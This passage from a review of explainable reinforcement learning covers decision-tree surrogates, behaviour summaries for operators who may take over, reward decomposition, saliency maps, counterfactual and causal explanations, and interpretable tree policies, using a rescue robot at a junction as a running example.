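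Bastani and colleagues also proved that a policy with higher agreement can perform worse. Suppose a search has 100 decisions. The gap between the best and worst actions is 2 at the junction and 0.1 at each of the 99 corridor steps. A tree that takes the wrong action only at the junction has a fidelity of 99% but loses 2 points of reward, while a tree that does so only on ten corridor steps has a fidelity of 90% but loses 1 point. To improve accuracy on the decisions that matter, the training procedure gives more weight to states with a large gap, the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses.

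People also have to be able to read the result. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that large trees of this kind are explainable only in principle, because a person can't work through them to see why the policy chose an action. Recent results show how hard it is to make a tree both faithful to the network and small. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to networks that steer a team of simulated drones. Trees with up to 15 questions before a decision matched 97.9% of the networks' actions, but each had about 1,800 branching points. Limiting the depth to ten questions reduced the match to 91.2%. On a different task, power grid control, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports a far smaller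 tree, with 100 end points, that agreed with the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest reading only the parts of a tree that lead to likely collisions, which leaves eight to 15 nodes to read. This is a sensible compromise for a safety inspector, but a teammate won't learn from it what the drone will do when a collision is unlikely.

People also have to define the terms the trees use, just as they do for the answers to questions. Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 candidate features for the trees, such as the distance to the nearest target. When the trees had only the drones' raw observations, fidelity fell to 78.2%.

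Even 97.9% agreement between the trees and the networks guarantees little about safety. A disagreement rate of 2.1% over a 200-step mission means about four different moves, any of which could in theory cause a crash. Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case formula allows the network's collision probability to exceed the tree's by up to 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. The trees were less accurate about success. They predicted that the drones would capture every target in 43.8% of missions, but the networks did so in 48.2%. Most of the disagreements (68%) occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range.

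Tests of whether people understand a surrogate can miss these differences. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), participants saw a decision tree and scenes from Ms. Pac-Man, and predicted which action the tree would choose. The experimenters marked the answers against the tree, not the original network, so a participant could get full marks and still mispredict the network wherever the two differ.

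### Summaries for someone who can take over

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies how to help an operator decide when to intervene. The operator can stop an agent at any time and take control for a fixed number of steps, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Taking over makes sense only if the operator expects to gain more than the penalty by being in control. For example, an operator who expects to gain 8 points by steering should take over if the penalty is 5. Menkes and colleagues doubt that people can absorb an explanation of each state in real time and decide at once, so they explain the agent beforehand.

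Researchers have proposed three ways of scoring a set of clips that summarizes an agent's behavior, and have tested one of them with users. Under the tested method, a summary is good if someone could learn to imitate the agent from it. For each candidate set, software trains a simple prediction model on those clips alone, then measures how well the model predicts the agent's actions in states that aren't in the clips. Trying every possible set would take too long, so a search algorithm repeatedly recombines the higher-scoring ones.

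The agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane highway and was deliberately flawed. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy that relied on a single action, either accelerating or braking. The 160 participants watched a summary of five episodes, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had watched a high-scoring summary chose better than those who had watched a low-scoring one (p = 0.02) and more often recognized the leftmost lane as the place to intervene.

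This task is closer to the operator's job than picking the better Pac-Man player, but the two still differ. Participants knew that one scene in each pair was supposed to call for a takeover, but an operator has to notice the moment while the robot is moving. The study compared good summaries with bad ones, so it doesn't show how people would have done with HIGHLIGHTS clips or with no summary. The flaw also covered a whole lane, whereas a fault that appeared once in a thousand states would hardly affect the score, which averages over the states that the agent meets in ordinary driving.

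Another problem is that one dramatic clip can dominate the viewer's mental model. In an earlier pilot study, when a summary contained a collision, people tended to match it with other scenes containing collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes.

### What summaries hide about rare states

A summary may be most likely to omit the states that a crew most needs to know about. If the search robot meets a collapsed floor in one state out of 1,000, a surrogate can handle every such floor wrongly and still have a fidelity of 99.9%. Written rules have the same weakness. When Terra and colleagues let their software discard the less common 30% of cases in each group, agreement with the network rose from 63.1% to 67.4%. They conclude that the infrequent cases are mostly outliers. That may be reasonable for antennas, but in a burning building an outlier could be the kind of case the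 operator is there to handle.

Showing only an agent's rare or difficult moments can mislead viewers. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed people clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, and analysed 77 sets of answers. Clips of only the worst or rarest moments could make all three agents seem equally prone to failure, and clips of only favourable moments were also misleading. Pairing common situations with rare ones worked better overall, although no selection method gave a correct impression of every agent. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on overall performance so that viewers can tell whether a failure in a clip is typical.

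Clips can also hide differences between policies. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects but differ greatly in overall ability. Summaries of robot teams can also miss how the robots coordinate. According to *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), showing each robot's most likely sequence of tasks side by side may not match what the robots are most likely to do together.

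Some situations never occur in the recordings. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, give the example of an agent that always starts in the same room during training. Once it has learned a good route, it follows nearly the same path every time, so no selection of clips can show what it would do in a room it never enters.

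Their remedy pauses the agent partway through a run, lets a separate exploring policy move it somewhere unfamiliar, and returns control to the original policy. People who watched these clips did better than people who watched ordinary ones on one of two tasks about the agent's behaviour from a new starting point. The method reaches only places that exist in the training environment, so engineers would have to add collapsed floors to the simulator before a crew could see how the search robot behaves near them.

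## Explaining a single decision of a learned policy

A crew learns from a summary what the robot usually does, but the operator at the junction is asking about one turn, which may not follow the usual pattern. Iucci (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, applied Hayes and Shah's question-answering method to a simulated warehouse robot that had learned to adjust its speed near obstacles. The method produced the rule that the robot stops when an obstacle is critically close, within about 30 centimetres. Stopping was the robot's most frequent choice at that distance, but when it was already moving slowly, it stopped only 38% of the time and sped up 19% of the time. The rule doesn't explain why the robot has just sped up. Iucci suggests examining such choices one at a time by breaking down the reward behind them.

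### Splitting the reward into parts

A reward is often a sum of several things that designers care about, and ordinary Q-learning blends them into one value. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), keep the parts separate. The agent learns one value Q_c for each type of reward c, and adds them up to choose an action:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

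Suppose the search robot's designers reward progress through the building and deduct points for damage and battery use. At the junction, the left corridor is short, but crossing the rubble on its floor could damage the robot's tracks.

| Type of reward | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Damage | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Battery | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | +2 |

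A display can show the columns as bars. To shorten the comparison, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Turning right has one disadvantage, the loss of 3 points of progress. Its advantage of 4 on damage outweighs that loss, so the message can be "I turned right to avoid damage." If the advantage on damage had been only 2.5, the explanation would also have needed the battery advantage of 1, bringing the total to 3.5. A companion set lists the disadvantages that made those reasons necessary, here the lost progress. With three types of reward, the explanation is only slightly shorter than the full comparison, but the method can save more for agents that play the video game Dota 2, which learn from more than ten.

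The bars are only accurate if the robot learns the parts in the right way. After each step, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues corrects every part using the same next action a⁺, the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

An earlier method calculated each part of the value as if the robot's next action would be the best one for that part alone. The progress value could then be based on the robot driving on over the rubble, while the damage value was based on it turning back. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. The sum of its gold and treasure values corresponded to a future in which it collected both, although its policy collected neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their own rule converges to the correct parts when the values are stored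 in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in the same grid world the learned parts came very close to the true ones.

When a robot chooses the action with the highest total, the bars show the numbers that determined its choice but not where those numbers came from. The operator can see that the robot expects damage on the left, but can't tell whether it detected the rubble or reacted to a shadow. As Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, a single value also doesn't show when outcomes are expected. The −5 could stand for damage in the first metre or at the far end. They instead explain an action by the outcomes expected at each future step.

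Reward decomposition is not fully post hoc, because engineers must choose the reward types before training and can't add the bars to a finished policy that learned from a single number. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The bars then describe the second network, which affects the choice only indirectly.

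### A warehouse robot's choice of speed

Iucci, Hata and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, applied reward decomposition to robots that share a workspace with people. In Iucci's thesis, on which the paper is based, the robot's navigation software plans a path and a speed, and a learned safety module multiplies the speed by one of 12 factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4. The reward is split into five types: distance from obstacles, suitable speed, progress to the goal, turning away from obstacles, and collisions.

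In one scene, the robot was surrounded by obstacles, including a person, and stopped. Stopping scored better than driving at 0.7 of the planned speed on every reward type except collisions, where the two were equal. In another scene, the robot turned quickly towards an exit with an obstacle in the way. It chose 0.9 of the planned speed, although 0.4 would have earned the most reward. After training, the robot chose the highest-scoring fraction of the planned speed 44% of the time and one of the best three 62% of the time, compared with 8% and 25% for random choices.

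Iucci's charts show the reward that the designers' formula would have given for each speed, not the robot's own estimates. If they showed its estimates, a robot that acts on the highest total would never choose a speed with a lower total. The charts therefore help a developer judge whether the choice was good, but they don't explain why the robot made it. The collision bar stays at zero unless the robot hits something, so it can't warn an operator of a near miss, whereas a learned value for collisions could. The thesis reports that the charts and the policy descriptions were useful for debugging, but it includes no test with warehouse workers.

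### Marking what the network responds to

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most influence a network's output. One way to produce it is to alter one part i at a time and measure how far the output moves:

saliency(i) = | Q(s, a) − Q(s with part i altered, a) |

Suppose software erases the rubble from the robot's camera image and the network's estimated value of turning left rises from 1 to 4. The rubble gets a saliency of 3, the size of the change, and appears bright on the operator's screen. Erasing a door frame changes the value by 0.1, so the frame stays dark. Unlike reward decomposition, this method works on a network that is already trained.

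The rubble would appear just as bright on the map if erasing it had lowered the value from 1 to −2, as could happen with a policy that had learned to associate rubble with trapped people. The map therefore looks similar whether the policy avoids rubble or seeks it out, and an operator who sees the bright area will probably assume the more familiar explanation.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the explanations they draw from them are often subjective and impossible to refute. They turned such explanations into predictions and tested them by changing the scene in Atari games. In the case of the search robot, if the explanation is that it avoids rubble, the prediction is that it will turn left when someone moves the rubble to the right. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps are better for exploring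 a policy than for explaining it. Practice seems to have changed little, since *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds only two earlier studies that systematically analysed saliency maps of such agents.

Saliency maps have also done little to help people predict what an agent will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match maps of a Pac-Man agent to the right game scenes, but they predicted its moves no better with the maps than with plain screenshots. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests four kinds of explanation, including a saliency map, by asking people to work out an agent's goal.

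### Bars, maps, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared reward bars and saliency maps. Their 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map. One group saw bars for six types of reward, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which area the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

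Participants who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. The difference between all participants who saw the bars and all who did not was also significant (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for the maps was not (p = 0.086).

The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, ten had seen saliency maps. Only eight people noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent expected these penalties because its training method estimated the value of a policy that still made random exploratory moves, some of them against friendly forces. The finished agent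 no longer made those moves, but its values still allowed for them. Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned that this method could produce misleading bars. In this case the bars accurately showed a fault in the agent's estimates, which is useful to a developer but could alarm an operator whose robot is choosing sensibly.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Some participants tried to account for everything on the screen, while those without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. At another decision, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong, apparently because they needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

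Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, but those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Having both explanations also added more time than either the bars or the maps did alone. An operator with a few seconds at the junction could hardly use both.

A newer experiment also casts doubt on whether explanations of single decisions are enough on their own. The *xSRL* (2024) studies of simulated navigation agents, some safe and some unsafe, had 270 participants in total.

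| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 48% | 69% |
| Whole policy | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

Adding explanations of single decisions to a description of the whole policy raised scores by a few points for safe agents but did not raise them for unsafe agents, where the operator needs help more.

### What would have changed the decision

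A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the situation that would have led the robot to act differently. Without the rubble, the expected damage on the left might be −2 instead of −5. The left total would then be 8 − 2 − 2 = 4, which is more than 3, and the robot could report "I would have turned left if the floor had been clear." Clearing only part of the rubble would also change the decision, as long as the expected damage on the left were smaller than 3. This explanation links the decision to something the operator can see and perhaps change.

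A counterfactual can also change the robot's goal, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work. If damage counted a quarter as much, left would score 4.75 and right 3.75, although a robot trained on that reward might have learned other values. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in another sense. Its software simulates the rejected action and compares the predicted results. A user can also ask what would happen if the agent behaved more cautiously. An operator deciding whether to steer the robot left needs that forecast, but someone who wants to know what triggered the right turn needs to see what change in the situation would have made the robot choose left.

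Useful counterfactual changes are hard to find when the input is a camera image. The smallest change that flips the decision may be a set of scattered pixel changes that mean nothing to a firefighter. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied them to learned policies only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

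Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate a picture of the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. The agent already has a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They train a second network to predict, from the preferred action and its result, what the scene should have looked like beforehand.

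In one study, 70 people saw a video and four snapshots of an agent failing to make coffee in a simulated kitchen after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. For each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a picture of the scene the agent would have needed. Participants then chose the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of object and event. Those who saw the extra pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The group with the extra pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower workload, and took no longer.

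This is a much larger benefit than Anderson and colleagues found, but the task suited the pictures. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that it would fail when something moved. A picture of what the agent needed was therefore close to a picture of the original kitchen, and participants could look for what had changed. A search robot trained in thousands of buildings has no single original building to compare with. The backward network also learns from the agent's own experience, so its pictures may be poor in unfamiliar places, where an operator is most likely to ask for an explanation.

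The search is easier when engineers have written the robot's decision structure. A behaviour tree is a chart of conditions and actions that a robot runs through repeatedly in a fixed order. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) converts the tree into a causal model, then changes one variable after another until the robot's decision changes. In the paper's example, a care robot ends a memory exercise after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below.

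Love and colleagues checked the method on randomly generated trees, but did not test the answers on users. They altered one variable at a time, and in the 687 cases where this changed the robot's behaviour, the explanations always included the altered variable. The average answer took less than 0.03 seconds, fast enough for the junction. However, the test doesn't penalize extra explanations, and one question about a small example tree had eight possible answers, so the method still needs a way to choose among them. It can also miss causes if engineers leave out a link between variables, and it can't be applied directly to a network trained by reinforcement learning, which has no tree to convert.

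### Following an action to its consequences

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an action by what it leads to. Its action influence model is a graph of the variables in the agent's world, with arrows for the effects of each action. People draw the arrows by hand, and software learns an equation for each arrow during the agent's training to estimate the size of the effect.

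To answer "why?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward, then reports only the first and last links. Turning right keeps the search robot off the rubble, which protects its tracks so that it can finish the search. The software answers, "I turned right to stay off the rubble, because the goal is to finish the search." To answer "why not left?", it also follows the chain for turning left and reports only where the two chains differ.

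In the experiment, 120 people watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. After each of five short clips, they could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
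| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. The causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and better than a list of the variables an action was likely to increase (p = 0.034). The more detailed version of the causal explanations was not significantly better than either. Unlike Anderson and colleagues, Madumal and colleagues found an improvement in prediction, perhaps because their participants chose their own questions and read the answers before the test began.

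The explanations had no significant effect on trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a significant rise in trust. Their display also showed how well the agent was performing and how it would do in similar situations. This information is more relevant to whether to trust the agent than a reason for one move is.

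The graph describes how actions affect the world, not how the network chooses them. Madumal and colleagues therefore checked whether their model could predict the agent's next action. Using linear equations, the model was right 95% of the time in StarCraft, where the agent had only four actions and nine variables, but 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. As with Hayes and Shah's answers, a model that predicts actions well can still give the wrong reason for them. For example, it could cite rubble when the network responded to the corridor's width.

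## Building policies that people can read

Engineers can build models that people can read instead of refining explanations that may give the wrong reasons. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that they should do so whenever the stakes are high. A search robot with such a policy would need no separate explanation of its right turn, because the operator's tablet would show the actual rule the robot followed.

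### Why a separate explanation can be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that copies most of what the original model does. She claims that such "explanations must be wrong". If the copy matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so they must differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell when it is wrong can't fully trust the explanation or the model behind it.

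Even if a simple model closely matches another model's predictions, that doesn't establish that the two use the same factors. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. The journalists' model could then predict the scores using a factor that COMPAS never used.

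People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know they have to allow for it themselves. Similarly, an operator who could read the robot's whole policy would see that it leaves out radio reception, which a message about a warm patch would not reveal.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data that already consist of meaningful features. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict power failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models to find errors in the data, then correcting them.

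The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that copy a whole model. An explanation of one decision can be exact without replacing the network, as when reward bars show the same numbers the robot added up. Rudin objects to these explanations for a different reason, that they may omit too much to be useful. She shows saliency maps that look almost the same whether they explain why a picture contains a husky or why it contains a flute.

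The argument is stronger when an agent must make many decisions in sequence. If errors are independent, an explanation that is right at 90% of junctions will be right at all ten junctions of a search only 35% of the time. But readable policies are also harder to build for such tasks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, points out that rewards may arrive late, each action affects later states, and the agent has to collect its own data. Rudin and her coauthors knew of no general method for making deep reinforcement learning both readable and effective.

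### Training a decision tree

A readable policy for the junction could be a decision tree with two levels of tests.

| First test: is the right side more than 5 °C warmer? | Second test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Battery above 20% | Turn right |
| Yes | Battery at 20% or below | Turn left |
| No | Left corridor blocked | Turn right |
| No | Left corridor open | Turn left |

If the right side is 8 °C warmer and the battery is at 60%, the robot turns right, and the first row fully explains why. The operator can also see before the mission that the tree never checks whether the right corridor is blocked, so a warm right side could send the robot into rubble.

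Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient descent, which relies on calculating how a small change to each number in the policy would affect the expected reward. This fails for an ordinary decision tree. If the right side is 8 °C warmer, lowering the threshold from 5 °C to 4.9 °C changes nothing, so the calculation doesn't show whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by making the tests soft during training. A soft test gives the "yes" branch a weight between 0 and 1:

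μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of their weights, b is the threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer changes from no to yes.

Suppose the first test has two inputs. One is the temperature difference divided by 10 °C, with a weight of 2. The other is how clearly the microphone picks up a voice on the right, scored from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1.5. The threshold is 1 and α is 1. If the right side is 2 °C warmer and the voice scores 0.9, the sum is 0.4 + 1.35 − 1 = 0.75, which gives the "yes" branch a weight of 0.68. If that branch leads to a right turn 90% of the time and the "no" branch 10% of the time, the robot turns right with a probability of 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1, or 64%. Every number now affects the outcome slightly, so training can adjust them all.

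Silva and colleagues recommend policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly. In a problem with four states, Q-learning could settle at five different thresholds, only one of them correct. The policy gradient could settle at only one threshold, which was very close to the correct one.

A soft tree is hard to read because each test mixes all the inputs and every branch contributes to the action, so Silva and colleagues make the tree crisp after training. Each test keeps only the input with the largest weight and gives a yes-or-no answer, and each leaf, or end point, keeps only its most probable action. In the example, heat has the larger weight, so the test becomes "more than 5 °C warmer", as in the table. The right side is only 2 °C warmer, so if the left corridor is open, the robot now turns left, away from the voice.

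How much this conversion costs depends on the task. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Crisp tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| Fighting in StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The crisp tree balanced the pole almost perfectly but failed to land the spacecraft well. It still did better on every task than a tree fitted to the recorded actions of the best trained model.

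The wildfire tree shows what people can learn by reading a policy. It checks only how far the fires are to the north and west, and never sends a drone south or east. That works in the simulation, where fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A firefighter who read the tree could see that it would fail if the wind changed direction, but could not learn this from its high score.

Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to work out what pole-balancing policies would do. Participants were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, and rated both as easier to use. However, the pole problem has only four inputs, so the study provides little evidence about larger trees.

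Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, keep the tree crisp throughout training to avoid the problems of converting it afterwards. The robot always acts on yes-or-no answers, and the software uses the soft version only to calculate adjustments to the tree. With this method, a robot that ignored the voice would miss people during training and could learn to add a separate test for the voice.

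These trees can also control steering and acceleration, which take continuous values. Each leaf holds a short formula based on a few inputs. In simulated driving, the trees matched the alternatives or beat them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. Engineers can quickly check such a tree for dangerous outputs, such as hard acceleration when a person is within five metres.

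### Naming the subtask

Engineers can also make just part of a policy readable. In a hierarchical policy, a manager picks a subtask and a worker carries it out. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) presents Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents, which use this design to play Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together. The manager chooses from eleven named subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a twelfth option called "unknown". The worker then moves the character based on that choice.

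The two parts learn separately. The worker gains a point for completing the assigned subtask and loses one for doing something else. The manager then learns which subtasks lead to the most soup. In the search robot, the manager might choose "search right corridor", and the worker would control the tracks.

A display can show this subtask without guessing, because the worker receives it as an input. It can't show why the manager chose that subtask. The manager is a neural network, and *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) points out that it has no internal record of the alternatives or of why it changed its choice. The worker's movements are equally opaque. The subtask "search right corridor" would not explain why the robot scraped along the left wall.

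The subtask can also change before the robot finishes it, because the manager chooses again at every step, which meant five times a second in the tests with people. An operator who reads "search right corridor" therefore can't be sure that the robot will reach the far end.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that teams of a person and a hierarchical agent scored over 18% higher than teams whose agent had trained alongside the same kinds of partner but without a hierarchy. The 71 participants also rated the hierarchical agents as more understandable, although nobody told them the agent's current subtask. Named subtasks may therefore make behaviour easier to follow even without a display. When the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and paired each agent with a copy of itself, the hierarchical agents scored more than ten times as high as the others.

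Someone still has to define the subtasks. This is easy in Overcooked, where every subtask ends when the player presses the one key used to pick up, put down or serve something. It is harder for a search through a burning building, which doesn't divide as neatly.

### Editing a teammate's policy

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) replace the manager with a decision tree. The tree tests named facts, such as what each player is holding, and each leaf gives probabilities for actions such as "get an onion". A conventional path planner then moves the character. People can therefore read the reason for each choice as well as the choice itself, except for the chance involved in picking among the actions.

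Fifty people each played four rounds of a modified Overcooked in each of two kitchens, trying to score as high as possible in the last round. The experimenters assigned ten people to each of five conditions.

| Teammate | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | Participants could change its tests, actions and probabilities |
| Retrained tree | Software retrained it for five minutes to suit the participant, then displayed it |
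| Visible tree | Participants saw the tree but could not change it |
| Hidden tree | Participants had the same tree but never saw it |
| Neural network | Participants saw nothing |

In one kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other, teams with the neural network achieved significantly higher best scores than teams in any tree condition. However, several people with editable trees beat the network teams' best score in the last two rounds.

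In the other kitchen, players could work alone but earned more by sharing ingredients. The network again beat the retrained, visible and hidden trees. So did the editable tree, which did not differ significantly from the network. Only teams with editable or retrained trees improved significantly over the four rounds.

With its training partner, the network scored 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree. Because the network already performed better, comparing it with the tree doesn't isolate the effect of readability. The visible and hidden trees were the same policy, so comparing them does, and seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit. However, the trees had only two or three leaves after the researchers removed redundant branches, so there was little to see. With ten people per group, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

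Letting people edit a readable policy worked better than only letting them look at it, but some participants rated the editor highly and others poorly. In the second kitchen, people who already knew decision trees improved more than those who did not. No condition in that kitchen came close to the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored by sharing ingredients. A fire crew could edit a search policy after an exercise, but could hardly do so at the junction.

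### Explanations from a hierarchy

Hierarchies may also improve explanations of networks that people can't read. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that talks with groups. A flat model chooses directly among ten combinations of whom to address and what kind of remark to make. A hierarchical model chooses in stages, for example whether to start a topic or respond, then whether to ask a question or make a statement, then whether to address one person or everyone. On recorded conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted suitable behaviour.

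These stages have readable names, but neural networks still make the decisions. The researchers therefore fitted surrogate trees, one for the flat model and one for each decision in the hierarchy, and had a language model turn the branches into sentences. Rudin's objection to explaining black-box models after the fact applies to all of these trees.

Twenty people watched clips of the robot. In 80 side-by-side comparisons, they chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the flat one 23 times. Their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly (3.59 for hierarchical and 3.34 for flat), and neither explanation helped them predict what the robot would do. The hierarchical explanations drew on several trees instead of one, so people may simply have preferred more detail.

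### Cameras and complex movement

Critics object that readable policies lag behind neural networks when a robot sees through cameras or makes complex movements. Most of the successes above depend on inputs that people had already named. Silva and colleagues replaced the StarCraft screen with 37 numbers describing the units, and the kitchen trees received facts instead of pixels. A test such as "pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.3" would mean nothing to an operator. *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the same point about an earlier rule-based method, which can't use raw images unless other software first extracts facts from them.

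Engineers can put a vision network in front of the tree to supply it with named facts. The operator could then read how the tree used those facts to reach a decision, but not how the network detected them. Rudin argues that designers can build some readability into vision models without losing accuracy, though she concedes that readability is much harder to define for these models.

The driving trees are only a partial answer for movement, because a car that follows lanes needs far fewer coordinated movements than a robot climbing over rubble. Paleja and colleagues also proved that their trees can approximate any continuous function if they are deep enough, but people can't read a very deep tree. A hierarchy is more promising for the search robot. A small tree could choose the corridor while a neural network controls the tracks, so the operator could read the decision that matters most at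 the junction.

Unlike a surrogate, a tree that controls the robot has no network to match, so a small tree is as faithful as a large one. The tree only has to search well, but whether it can remains uncertain. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a tree method outperformed the neural networks on four of 17 tasks.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require suppliers of opaque models to report how well readable ones perform. A fire brigade buying a robot could ask for the same figures and judge whether a readable policy is worth a slower search.

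## Closing the gap between what the person expects and what the robot does

An operator could read a robot's entire decision tree and still be puzzled when it turns right at a junction, because they expected it to clear the short corridor first. On one view, only this mismatch needs explaining. A message about the right turn would add nothing for an operator who already expected it. If the turn is unexpected, the operator's model of the robot or the building must differ from the robot's, and the explanation should correct that difference.

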